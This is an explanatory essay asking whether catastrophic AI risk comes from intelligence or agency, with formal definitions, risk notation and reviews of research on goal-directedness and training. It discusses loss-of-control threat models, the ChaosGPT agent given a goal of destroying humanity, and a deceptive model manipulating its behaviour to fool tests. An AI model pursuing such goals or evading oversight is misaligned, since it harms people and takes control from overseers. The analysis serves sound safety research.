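# Does the risk from AI systems come from their intelligence or from their agency?

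## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers and policymakers who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about what makes an AI system dangerous. Some think the danger comes from intelligence, meaning how well a system can model the world, predict and solve problems, regardless of what it is used for. Others think it comes from agency, the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions to bring about outcomes. Still others think a catastrophe would require both, and some doubt that intelligence and agency can be separated. The dispute matters for deciding whether to limit how capable AI models become or how freely they are allowed to act.

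Two hypothetical systems illustrate the disagreement. One is an oracle, a system that only answers questions or makes predictions. Its knowledge of virology and cryptography exceeds any specialist's, but it takes a typed question, returns a written answer and stops. The other is an office agent built on a much weaker model, about as competent as a new clerk. It runs all night with access to a company's email, payments and cloud servers, and nobody approves its steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, draws much the same contrast. A system that acts, examines the result and continues without approval has more chances to turn one instruction into a long run of consequential actions.

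People can disagree about whether the oracle or the office agent is more dangerous. Someone who fears engineered diseases will worry more about the oracle, since one malicious user with the right question might be enough to cause an outbreak. Someone who fears mistakes that nobody catches in time will worry more about the office agent, which could empty a bank account overnight. Others may find neither very alarming, because the oracle does nothing by itself and the office agent, with only a clerk's ability, could not outwit the people who would switch it off. On that view, the danger starts when someone puts the oracle's model inside the agent. A sceptic may doubt that the oracle could exist at all, because working out a hard answer already takes planning.

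### From language model to agent

Engineers today would probably build both systems around a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. It contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs improve, so nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand.

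The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, describes several stages of training. The first, pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge. The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, it learns to predict what comes next. Predicting how a paragraph about chemistry continues is easier for a model that has learned some chemistry, so the model acquires knowledge as a by-product. Pretraining rewards predictions for matching text that already exists, not for having any effect on the world.

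Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises it, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. The scores may reflect which answers people prefer, or a computer may check the result, for example by running a program the model has written to see whether it works. Training is outcome-based when the reward depends on the results of the model's actions rather than on a match with given examples. Because the model is not shown which steps to take, training can reinforce any sequence of steps that reaches the rewarded result, including some that the developers did not foresee.

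In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because its moves favour winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to report accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but one that artificially gives double weight to one category is. By this test, a language model fresh from pretraining has no goals of its own, and developers typically add goal-directedness afterwards, when they tune it to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. But Bengio and colleagues note that even an untuned model can work towards a goal if someone writes the goal into its input, since the model then produces what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

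To act, a model also needs scaffolding, which is ordinary software that calls the model in a loop and gives it memory and tools. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) does not count a language model alone as an agent because it runs no lasting loop. Suppose a company asks its office agent to find out why the nightly payroll job keeps failing. The scaffolding sends the model this request and a list of permitted commands. The model writes a command to open a log file. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the file's contents to the model's input, and calls the model again. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say this cycle of planning, acting and observing separates an agent from a model that answers a prompt. The model's weights stay the same throughout, but the scaffolding runs its output on a computer instead of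 leaving it for a person to read.

Designs vary widely. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents, seven of which rely mainly on a simple sequential loop. One agent gives the model no tools to call and leaves the user to find the relevant files, while another offers 37 classes of action. The comparison also shows that it is hard to tell what makes an agent effective or dangerous, because two agents may differ in both model and scaffolding, and researchers often fail to separate the two.

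Training makes intelligence and agency even harder to separate. Scaffolding around a poor model makes a poor agent. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the skill of current agents to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which has made models better at planning multiple steps and using tools. Progress has been fastest in software engineering, where errors show up quickly and a computer can verify the output. The same kind of training improves performance in mathematics, so developers who try to improve a model's problem-solving often make it a better agent too.

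### Intelligence, capability and agency

Capability is intelligence as measured by performance on specified tasks. Testers observe capability rather than intelligence itself, and the two can diverge. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that connecting a system to a database may raise its score without changing the model's weights. A high score on a reasoning test also does not establish that a system can use tools reliably. The definition of intelligence used here leaves the report's question open, whereas some rival formal definitions count success at achieving goals as part of intelligence, which would largely settle the question by choice of words.

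Agency has several parts, and a system can have much of one and little of another:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, such as running code, sending messages or using the internet.
- *Goal-directedness* consists in choosing outputs for the outcomes they cause, and adapting when obstacles appear.
- *Autonomy* is how long and how widely a system acts without a person deciding or approving the steps.
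- *Planning horizon* is how far ahead the consequences lie that a system takes into account when it acts.

A chess engine is strongly goal-directed, but its affordances are limited to chess moves. A simple script that pays invoices every Friday can spend real money and run unattended for years, but it does not pursue a goal, because it does not look for another way to pay if a payment fails. None of the four parts requires consciousness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that reliably reaches checkmate whatever its opponent does. The program's behaviour shows agency, and we don't need to assume that it wants to win.

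Bengio and colleagues instead treat intelligence as one of three pillars of agency, alongside affordances and goal-directedness. That is a reasonable way to describe a complete agent, but if agency includes intelligence, it is awkward to ask which of the two matters more. Defining agency separately from intelligence avoids this problem.

Propensity, a separate term, is how often a system does something when it could. A model may be able to deceive its users but almost never do so, and a test of what it can do does not measure how often it deceives them.

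### Three kinds of harm

The kind of harm also matters. Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps cause. The system may work exactly as designed. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when an agent exposes a private photograph by passing it to an outside service during an ordinary task. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

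These harms depend on intelligence and agency to different degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. Misuse requires less of the system, because the human user supplies the goal and can carry out the steps. Sienicki and Sienicki write an expression for the factors behind each kind of harm. Both expressions include capability and access to the outside world, but only the one for misaligned systems includes autonomy and persistence. The two authors add that leaving a factor out does not prove it irrelevant. An agent that did the work would presumably still help a malicious user.

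Agency can change the kind of risk an AI system poses without being the only source of risk. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal means of halting AI agents, describes AI risk as moving from information to operations, because agents act on their outputs. It also points to the wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT as a sign that text alone can do harm.

### What "risk scales with intelligence" can mean

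Let R(I, A) be the risk from a system with intelligence I and agency A, with safeguards, users and everything else held fixed. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. Nobody can calculate R, because neither I nor A has an agreed unit and agency is several quantities rather than one. The notation is only meant to keep the two sides' claims distinct and show what each side is committed to.

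People who say that risk scales with intelligence may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the two rise together: among the systems that companies actually build, the more intelligent ones are riskier. This could be true even if intelligence contributed nothing. Suppose that only agency matters, but that developers give their smartest models the most tools and the most freedom. Agency then rises with intelligence, which we can write as A = a(I), and the slope of risk against intelligence is

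dR/dI = ∂R/∂I + (∂R/∂A) × (da/dI).

A chart of real systems shows only the left-hand side of the equation, so we can't use it to separate the two terms on the right. The first term, ∂R/∂I, is the risk that intelligence adds by itself. The remaining product is the risk that agency adds by rising alongside intelligence.

A stronger claim is that raising intelligence alone raises risk, or ∂R/∂I > 0. To test it, an experimenter has to change the model while keeping its tools, goals and freedom the same. The corresponding test for agency keeps the model and changes the scaffolding. This does not fully isolate agency, because better scaffolding also improves performance on many tasks, making the whole system more capable even though the model's weights are the same.

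The third claim concerns interaction. It is that extra intelligence adds more risk when agency is already high:

R(high, high) − R(low, high) > R(high, low) − R(low, low).

On this reading, replacing the office agent's model with the oracle's would add more danger than the same upgrade to a system that only answers questions. Evidence for this has to cover weak and strong models, each with and without agency, so an experiment that only compares a weak agent with a strong one cannot establish it. The same three readings apply to the claim that risk scales with agency.

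### Four positions

With these distinctions, the main positions look like this:

- Intelligence dominates. R depends mostly on I, and it is already large for a very intelligent system with almost no agency. Taking away the system's tools helps only a little.
- Agency dominates. Above some modest level of intelligence, R responds much more to A than to I. A brilliant oracle is a smaller worry than a mediocre agent with wide permissions.
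- The two multiply. Roughly, R = k × I × A for some constant k, so that risk disappears if either property is zero, and each makes the other worse.
- The two cannot be separated. No system combines very high I with very low A, so R has no value where the oracle is supposed to sit, and asking what happens when intelligence rises alone is asking about a machine that nobody could build.

Bengio and colleagues come close to the multiplying view where loss of control is concerned. They claim that a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together to pose that danger, so that removing any one of them would prevent most of it. Sienicki and Sienicki think plain multiplication too strong as a general rule, because a single zero then wipes out the whole risk. An oracle with no tools still has readers, and readers act on what it writes. They sketch a looser form in which every factor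 has a term of its own and every pair of factors has a joint term. Reduced to two factors, and without the S-shaped curve through which they pass the total, it is

R = αI + βA + γIA.

One more unit of intelligence then adds α + γA to the risk. Pure multiplication is the special case in which α and β are both zero, and someone who thinks risk comes mainly from intelligence expects α to be large. The general form seems the better starting point, since it allows intelligence and agency to interact without assuming that a system with no agency is harmless.

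Some people may also seem to disagree only because they have different harms in mind. The same person can consistently believe that the risk from misuse depends mostly on intelligence and that the risk from loss of control depends on intelligence multiplied by agency.

The inseparability view has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that high intelligence without agency is impossible in principle. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, rejects this, treating the two as separable in theory. But it also describes economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight, which drives developers towards autonomy. That supports the weak version, which holds that the separation is possible but developers in a competitive market will not maintain it. In the notation above, an oracle is possible, but da/dI is large.

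### Why the answer matters

If the risk comes mainly from intelligence, the most important safeguard is to limit how capable models become, which means acting before or during training. Tight permissions on a finished model would leave most of the risk in place. If the risk comes mainly from agency, society could keep building more capable oracles and focus on approval steps, restricted tools and short time limits. If the risk is the product of the two, limiting either one reduces it, and it makes sense to choose the limit with fewer drawbacks. If intelligence and agency are inseparable in principle, a policy of building ever more intelligent systems while keeping them passive would fail however carefully anyone enforced it.

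The two kinds of limit also differ in who can undo them. A customer who removes an approval step does not give the model a dangerous ability it never acquired. Restrictions on action take fewer resources to impose and leave the useful abilities intact, but they last only as long as someone enforces them. Scaffolding is ordinary software, so anyone who can send questions to an oracle can write a loop that requests the next action and carries it out.

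## Whether a system can be intelligent without being an agent

Some definitions of intelligence require agency, while others don't. Two people may therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Choosing a definition doesn't settle the factual question of whether a system can become very good at solving hard problems without learning to pursue goals.

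### Intelligence as success across environments

The best-known formal definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. After surveying definitions from psychology, they settle on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent answers with an action, which may change what the environment sends next. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and each environment has its own rule for what earns reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. The agent's intelligence is then

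Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
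- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit description.

No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate exact scores, but some comparisons are clear. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is a single complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in other environments. A crude program that records which actions have worked, and usually repeats them, scores higher.

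Two of Legg and Hutter's examples show how much agency a high score requires. In one, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar if it is right. The guess has no effect on the coins, so a pure forecaster can do as well as any agent. In the other, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest there for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom and earns 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64 over the first two turns, whereas climbing and then sliding earns 0 + 1/4.

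The sum includes both kinds of environment, so a system that never gives up a small reward now for a larger one later cannot score near the top. On this definition, planning is part of intelligence, and a highly intelligent system is an agent. However, the formula measures only behaviour and does not require anything inside the system to represent a goal.

Legg and Hutter consider a system that is intelligent but has no objective. They set it aside on the grounds that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That seems hasty in the case of an oracle, since people could check its answers and act on them.

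The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reads the definition as a measure of performance in decision making, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, to justify giving simple environments more weight. The choice of weights affects the oracle's ranking, since a pure forecaster could score near the top if tasks like the coin game carried almost all the weight.

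Even the ideal agent under this definition has a part that resembles an oracle. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It predicts what its environment will do by weighing every computable hypothesis about it, then plans the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* cites recent work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, with explicit planning added. A definition based on agents therefore allows a design in which a component that only predicts does most of the difficult computation.

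### Intelligence as prediction or problem-solving

Most intelligence tests for people require very little agency. Legg and Hutter call them static because they test knowledge and the ability to solve one-off problems, but do not directly measure how well someone learns from feedback over time. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, could take such a test. If intelligence means predicting accurately, a system can be very intelligent without favouring one outcome over another.

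Defining intelligence as problem-solving is more ambiguous, because solving a problem can mean finding an answer, such as the shape of a protein, or bringing about a result, such as getting a new drug to patients. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) points out that people do not usually regard AlphaFold as an agent, because it only predicts protein structures.

Chai and Railton nevertheless think that agency is central to how systems become intelligent. An agent acts on an expectation, observes whether the result matches it, and corrects its picture of the world if not. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input.

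This argument is about where intelligence comes from, and it does not show that the finished system must be an agent. A network could learn chess by playing millions of games and afterwards only evaluate positions for human players. Language models also learn from text by people who acted and observed the results, so the experience behind a model's knowledge need not be its own. The argument is stronger for questions nobody has answered yet, because somebody has to run the experiments. Even then, a human scientist could run them after asking the oracle which ones to try.

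### Measuring agency separately from intelligence

Definitions of agency that include intelligence can also make the two hard to separate. Bengio and colleagues count intelligence as one of the pillars of agency, but they still allow for intelligence without agency. Their example is people with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but have no affordances because they cannot act on the world. Under their definition, though, an experimenter cannot raise a system's intelligence while keeping its agency the same. If a company gives its office agent a smarter model, the agent's agency increases even though its tools, permissions and instructions have not changed.

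Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, try to define agency so that intelligence is not part of it. They propose three dimensions:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and patterns of decision from task to task, whatever the task requires.
- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions of its own without asking for clarification.
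- *Goal persistence* is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first approaches fail.

Boddy and Joseph want to measure these dimensions of agency from a model's internal activity, because a deceptive model could manipulate its behaviour. For each dimension, researchers would train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the corresponding pattern in the numbers that pass through the network. A second probe would supply a direction in which to shift those numbers, and software would adjust the shift until the first probe's reading reached a chosen level. This would turn agency up or down while the model runs. Boddy and Joseph say that the method still needs empirical validation, and their dimensions may be less independent of intelligence than they intend. For example, persisting after a failure requires finding another approach, so a system that cannot think of one will appear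 to give up.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and combine the four into a profile for each kind of agent. A profile is more informative than a single number, since a narrow assistant and a general-purpose system may need different rules. They do not try to separate agency from intelligence. Generality is close to what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence, so an agent that ranks higher on all four dimensions is probably also more intelligent.

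### A formal measure of goal-directedness

Researchers have made the most mathematical progress with goal-directedness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, begin with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, puts a number on how much it helps. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side of it and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has five steps:

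1. Choose a decision to explain and a goal to test. The decision here is which way the mouse walks. The goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at each level of success. To avoid extra assumptions, take the most random behaviour that achieves each level. The mouse then walks towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), where β is zero if it ignores the cheese and grows as it pursues the cheese more reliably.
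3. Find the value of β that best predicts the real mouse. For a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, e^β = 2, since 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.
4. Score the prediction by averaging the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the score for predicting at random, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

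A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure captures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. A mouse that wanders at random scores zero. The score is also zero if the decision cannot affect the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made it act at random more often. An optimal agent's score also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

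The measure does not separate effort from ability. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may care a great deal but have a poor sense of smell. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents, which may have a goal but repeatedly fail to reach it because their capabilities are limited. The study tested its agent's capabilities before altering the agent's environment and giving it tasks with several goals.

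*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a more direct correction proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Testers estimate an agent's abilities, calculate the best behaviour those abilities allow, and measure how close the agent comes to it. A weak agent that makes full use of its abilities would then score higher than a strong agent that makes little use of its own. Of these methods, this comes closest to measuring goal-directedness with intelligence held fixed.

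Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective, because goals do not have natural boundaries. A tennis player who wins might have wanted just to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour, and the player's goal-directedness score depends on which goal the tester specifies. They conclude that a score measures only how well a particular formal model fits a system. This is a good reason to distrust a single figure for how goal-directed a system is overall. The objection matters less when testers name a goal in advance, such as keeping administrators out of a server, and compare how two systems pursue it.

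### Four test cases

An ant colony has more agency than intelligence. It can choose the best of several nest sites, go to war and emigrate, although no single ant plans these things. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) say that a system has functional agency if it acts towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They argue that a system can have more functional agency than its parts. A colony plausibly meets these conditions to some degree, but it would do badly on almost any test of prediction or general problem-solving.

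A chess engine pursues one goal very effectively. It would score highly on goal-directedness towards winning, particularly over a long game, because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Its intelligence is close to zero on the Legg-Hutter scale, but someone who judges intelligence by skill at a single hard problem would rate it very highly.

A harder case is a classifier that has learned from records of grandmaster games to name the move a grandmaster would make in a given position. Its output is a label, like "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Suppose someone connects it to a machine that carries out the moves it names. The network has not changed, but it is now playing chess, and probably well. By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, its goal-directedness towards winning jumps from zero to a high value, because its outputs now affect the game. Bengio and colleagues would presumably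 deny that it has acquired a goal, since it learned only to match the records.

The two verdicts are easier to reconcile if the rules change so that the first player to lose all their pieces wins. An engine that searches through future positions needs only a new definition of winning to start giving its pieces away, but the classifier will keep naming the moves that grandmasters would have made under the old rules. Connecting the classifier to the board gave it affordances, so its moves have consequences, but it does not choose them for those consequences. A tester who watched only ordinary games would miss this difference. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and suggest that observing a system after a deliberate change might distinguish its true goals from apparent ones.

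A language model that has only been pretrained is the closest thing we have to the oracle, yet Miehling and colleagues place language models partway up their scale of functional agency. They say that a language model adapts to the conversation so far but relies on correlations between prompts and responses, whereas a self-driving car has a model of what its steering and braking will do. The pretrained model probably also has little preference rigidity, since a different prompt can make it write as a pacifist or a general. But it has learned a good deal about agency, because modeling how generals plan helps it predict how a general's memoirs continue.

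### Arguments that high intelligence requires agency

These cases show that a system can be fairly intelligent and have little agency. They do not show that this remains possible at the highest levels of intelligence, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

One argument that intelligence requires agency is that solving a hard problem takes planning. A system trying to prove a difficult theorem cannot examine every possible line of argument. It has to decide which lemma to try, notice when an approach is failing, and switch to a more promising one. It chooses steps for their likely results, which is goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues describe planning as a special kind of reasoning, and both as searches for a good solution among a vast number of possibilities.

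The argument seems right about hard problems, but it establishes only a limited kind of agency. The theorem prover chooses steps in a calculation, and its planning horizon ends when it finds a proof. It does not follow that the system cares what anyone does with the proof, or that it would try to obtain a bigger computer. Even writing a ten-year business plan can be a short task for a system. We don't know whether training that makes a system good at directing its own reasoning also makes it inclined to direct events outside it, and we can't learn this from the definition of planning.

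Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made a related argument about long tasks. No fixed list of instructions will get a company through its first five years, because suppliers fail and customers change their minds. A system that succeeds anyway must keep noticing when its plan has failed and finding another way to the same result. Soares says that a system that does this reliably wants the result in a behavioural sense, whatever is happening inside it. This is close to true by definition for a system that runs the company itself. It is less convincing for one that only advises the people who run it, since those people can notice the obstacles and come back with new questions.

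A more abstract argument relies on coherence theorems, mathematical results about consistent choice. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. A trader can sell it an apple for its banana, then a cherry for its apple, then a banana for its cherry, leaving it with the original banana and three pennies poorer. The theorems show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions of consistency, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Economists call such an agent rational, as Bengio and colleagues explain. The argument from intelligence to agency then runs as follows:

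1. A sufficiently intelligent system will not make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. A system that avoids such choices behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.
3. A system that maximises expected utility is pursuing a goal.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent system pursues a goal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the third step because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. But nobody would say that the robot pursues a goal in the sense that matters for safety. The conclusion of the theorems therefore applies to the robot as much as to a system trying to take over a company.

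The same problem affects attempts at measurement. MacDermott and colleagues note that every measure of goal-directedness has to exclude utility functions tailored to whatever the system happens to do. They do this by testing goals defined over states of the world, such as where the cheese ends up, rather than over the system's own actions. For the same reason, they think calculating how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little. Another approach is to penalise complicated utility functions.

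Shah's objection does not rule out a weaker argument. If a system already has fairly simple preferences about the outside world, greater intelligence will probably make it pursue them more consistently. But the preferences have to come from something other than intelligence. They might come from outcome-based training, a user's instructions, or imitation of people who have goals. The coherence theorems give no reason to expect such preferences in an oracle that learned only to make accurate predictions.

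### Logical and statistical independence

Someone who says that intelligence and agency are independent may mean that they are logically independent, which is to say that a system could, without contradiction, have a lot of one and little of the other. Or they may mean that the two are statistically independent, so that knowing how much a system has of one gives no information about how much it has of the other. Height and weight in people are logically independent but not statistically independent, since tall people tend to be heavier.

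Intelligence and agency are logically independent unless one is defined to include the other, as the ant colony and the language model suggest. Whether they are statistically independent depends on which systems are counted. Social insects are so numerous that they would dominate a count of individual animals. Adding rocks would produce a positive correlation, but only because rocks have neither property and animals have some of both. For AI policy, the relevant systems are those that companies are likely to build.

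Among those systems, intelligence and agency probably rise together, because the same training often improves both and competition pushes developers to make systems more autonomous. A highly intelligent oracle is unlikely to appear unless someone deliberately builds one and keeps it passive.

Test scores could show how strongly intelligence and agency are connected in AI systems. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he named the shared element the g-factor. Researchers can apply his technique, factor analysis, to AI models' benchmark scores. If one factor accounted for nearly all the variation, models that did better on exam questions would also do better on long tasks with tools. A second factor, found mainly in the long tasks, would mean that some models are better or worse at acting than expected from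 their general ability.

Such a factor would still measure ability. Boddy and Joseph complain that agent benchmarks mix intelligence with agency because they mostly record reasoning, choice of tools and completed tasks. A benchmark shows whether a model can finish a long task when assigned one. Two models with identical scores could behave very differently when they meet an obstacle that nobody has told them to overcome.

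## The argument that intelligence is the main source of risk

People who think that intelligence is the main source of risk don't have to believe that a brilliant system is dangerous while it sits idle. They can accept that a catastrophe also requires agency, and argue that agency will be present whenever a model is capable enough to do harm with it. Put together from several authors, the argument has four premises:

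1. An agent too weak to succeed is not a catastrophic threat.
2. Agency is cheap to add to a capable model, so intelligence is the scarce ingredient.
3. Someone will add it.
4. At a given level of usefulness, a weaker model in a scaffold is safer than a stronger model without one.

The first three premises are about timing. Suppose that at time T models become intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe, and that after a delay of d someone gives one of them the necessary goals, tools and freedom. A catastrophe then becomes possible at T + d. If d is a few weeks, that date depends mostly on how fast intelligence grows. If d is ten years, society has a decade to prepare, and could do so with the help of very capable systems that don't act by themselves. The fourth premise compares two ways of making AI more useful, and someone could reject it while accepting the other three.

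### Weak agents

In 2023 someone gave Auto-GPT, an early program that called a language model in a loop, the goal of destroying humanity. The resulting agent, ChaosGPT, came nowhere near succeeding. Auto-GPT was not much good at ordinary tasks either. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the discussion under Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that Auto-GPT "does not actually work". ChaosGPT had agency, tools and a destructive goal, but the model behind it lacked the ability to do anything with them.

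Premise 1 is weaker where nobody is resisting the system. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software went badly wrong. High-frequency traders can't put many people between the software and the market, so staff may struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. Software that is fast and has access to money can do this kind of damage without being intelligent. But a similar fault would cause a catastrophe only if someone had connected a weak program to something where one mistake could kill a great many people, such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Premise 1 therefore seems right about loss of control, where a system has to get past people who are trying to stop it, and mostly right about accidents.

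The premise implies that a catastrophe requires intelligence, but someone who worries mainly about agency can reply that a catastrophe also requires a system that acts. The premise therefore does not favour intelligence over agency. If intelligence matters more, it must be because agency is easier to supply than intelligence.

### The intelligence forklift

In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak used a forklift as a metaphor for how intelligence might be separate from agency. Barak is much weaker than a champion strongwoman who can walk 24 metres carrying 300 kilograms, but Barak driving a forklift is stronger than she is. In that sense strength belongs to the driver and forklift together, and almost anyone can drive the forklift. Barak called pretrained language models "intelligence forklifts". Such a model can continue any text, including one that poses a hard physics problem, but the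 driver has to supply the goal. The driver may be a person, or a small amount of extra training and software that turns the model into an agent.

Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, went into training it to predict text, and thought the same would be true of a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4. This share seemed likely to last because prediction uses text that already exists. A system that learns by acting has to wait for the result of each action, which is too slow for trillions of training steps. If intelligence grows with the computation spent on training, most of a system's intelligence should therefore come from learning to predict.

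Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) similarly argues that making a system intelligent is the hard part, and that making it an agent is more like prompt engineering, which means wording a model's instructions well. It sums this up with a line from an online comment, "The smart part is not the agent-y part." It adds that the remaining difficulty with agency is mostly working out what we want the agent to do.

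A recent example supports the claim that giving a model agency takes few resources. Exponential View's *Coherent agents* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a single developer's agent, now called OpenClaw, was downloaded tens of thousands of times within days. One person can't train a frontier model, so the agent's intelligence presumably came from models that large companies had already paid to train.

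### How much training now goes into reinforcement learning

The 99.9% figure is out of date. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, progress until 2023 came mostly from pretraining, which OpenAI scaled up by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but developers have since increasingly trained pretrained models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. In February 2026, Kantrowitz reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that most of the work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several leading developers, was now for reinforcement learning.

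Companies rarely publish the proportions, but Cursor, which makes a programming tool, is an exception. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than the base model's pretraining had taken. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20 on the same base. If that factor refers to computation, the earlier version must already have used at least a twentieth as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which is about 50 times Barak's proportion. Digital Applied claims that the leading developers in general now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but figures for one specialised programming model can't establish that.

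The share also depends on how people measure it. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed during pretraining, but at only 5–20% during reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating outputs. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours for the same number of calculations, so a developer who used a third of the training calculations for it would use half of the chip-hours. Counting companies' experiments would change the share again, because final training runs are a minority of their research and development computation.

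The share of training computation used for reinforcement learning also doesn't measure how much of a model's intelligence comes from it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models little for the computation it uses. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from letting a model do 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind such estimates is thin. If Ord is roughly right, reinforcement learning could make up half of a model's training while most of the model's knowledge still came from prediction.

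But prediction no longer accounts for most of the recent improvement. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that this approach for a time brought comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. That is compatible with Ord's pessimism if reinforcement learning helps a lot at first and less later. Barak may well have been right about where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but he was wrong to expect reinforcement learning to remain a small final step.

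Reinforcement learning often improves problem-solving and agency together, which matters for premise 2. Kantrowitz links the recent growth of reinforcement learning to agents that complete tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. If so, the delay d shrinks towards zero, which helps the overall argument. But it is then misleading to call intelligence scarce and agency cheap, because the same expensive training produces both.

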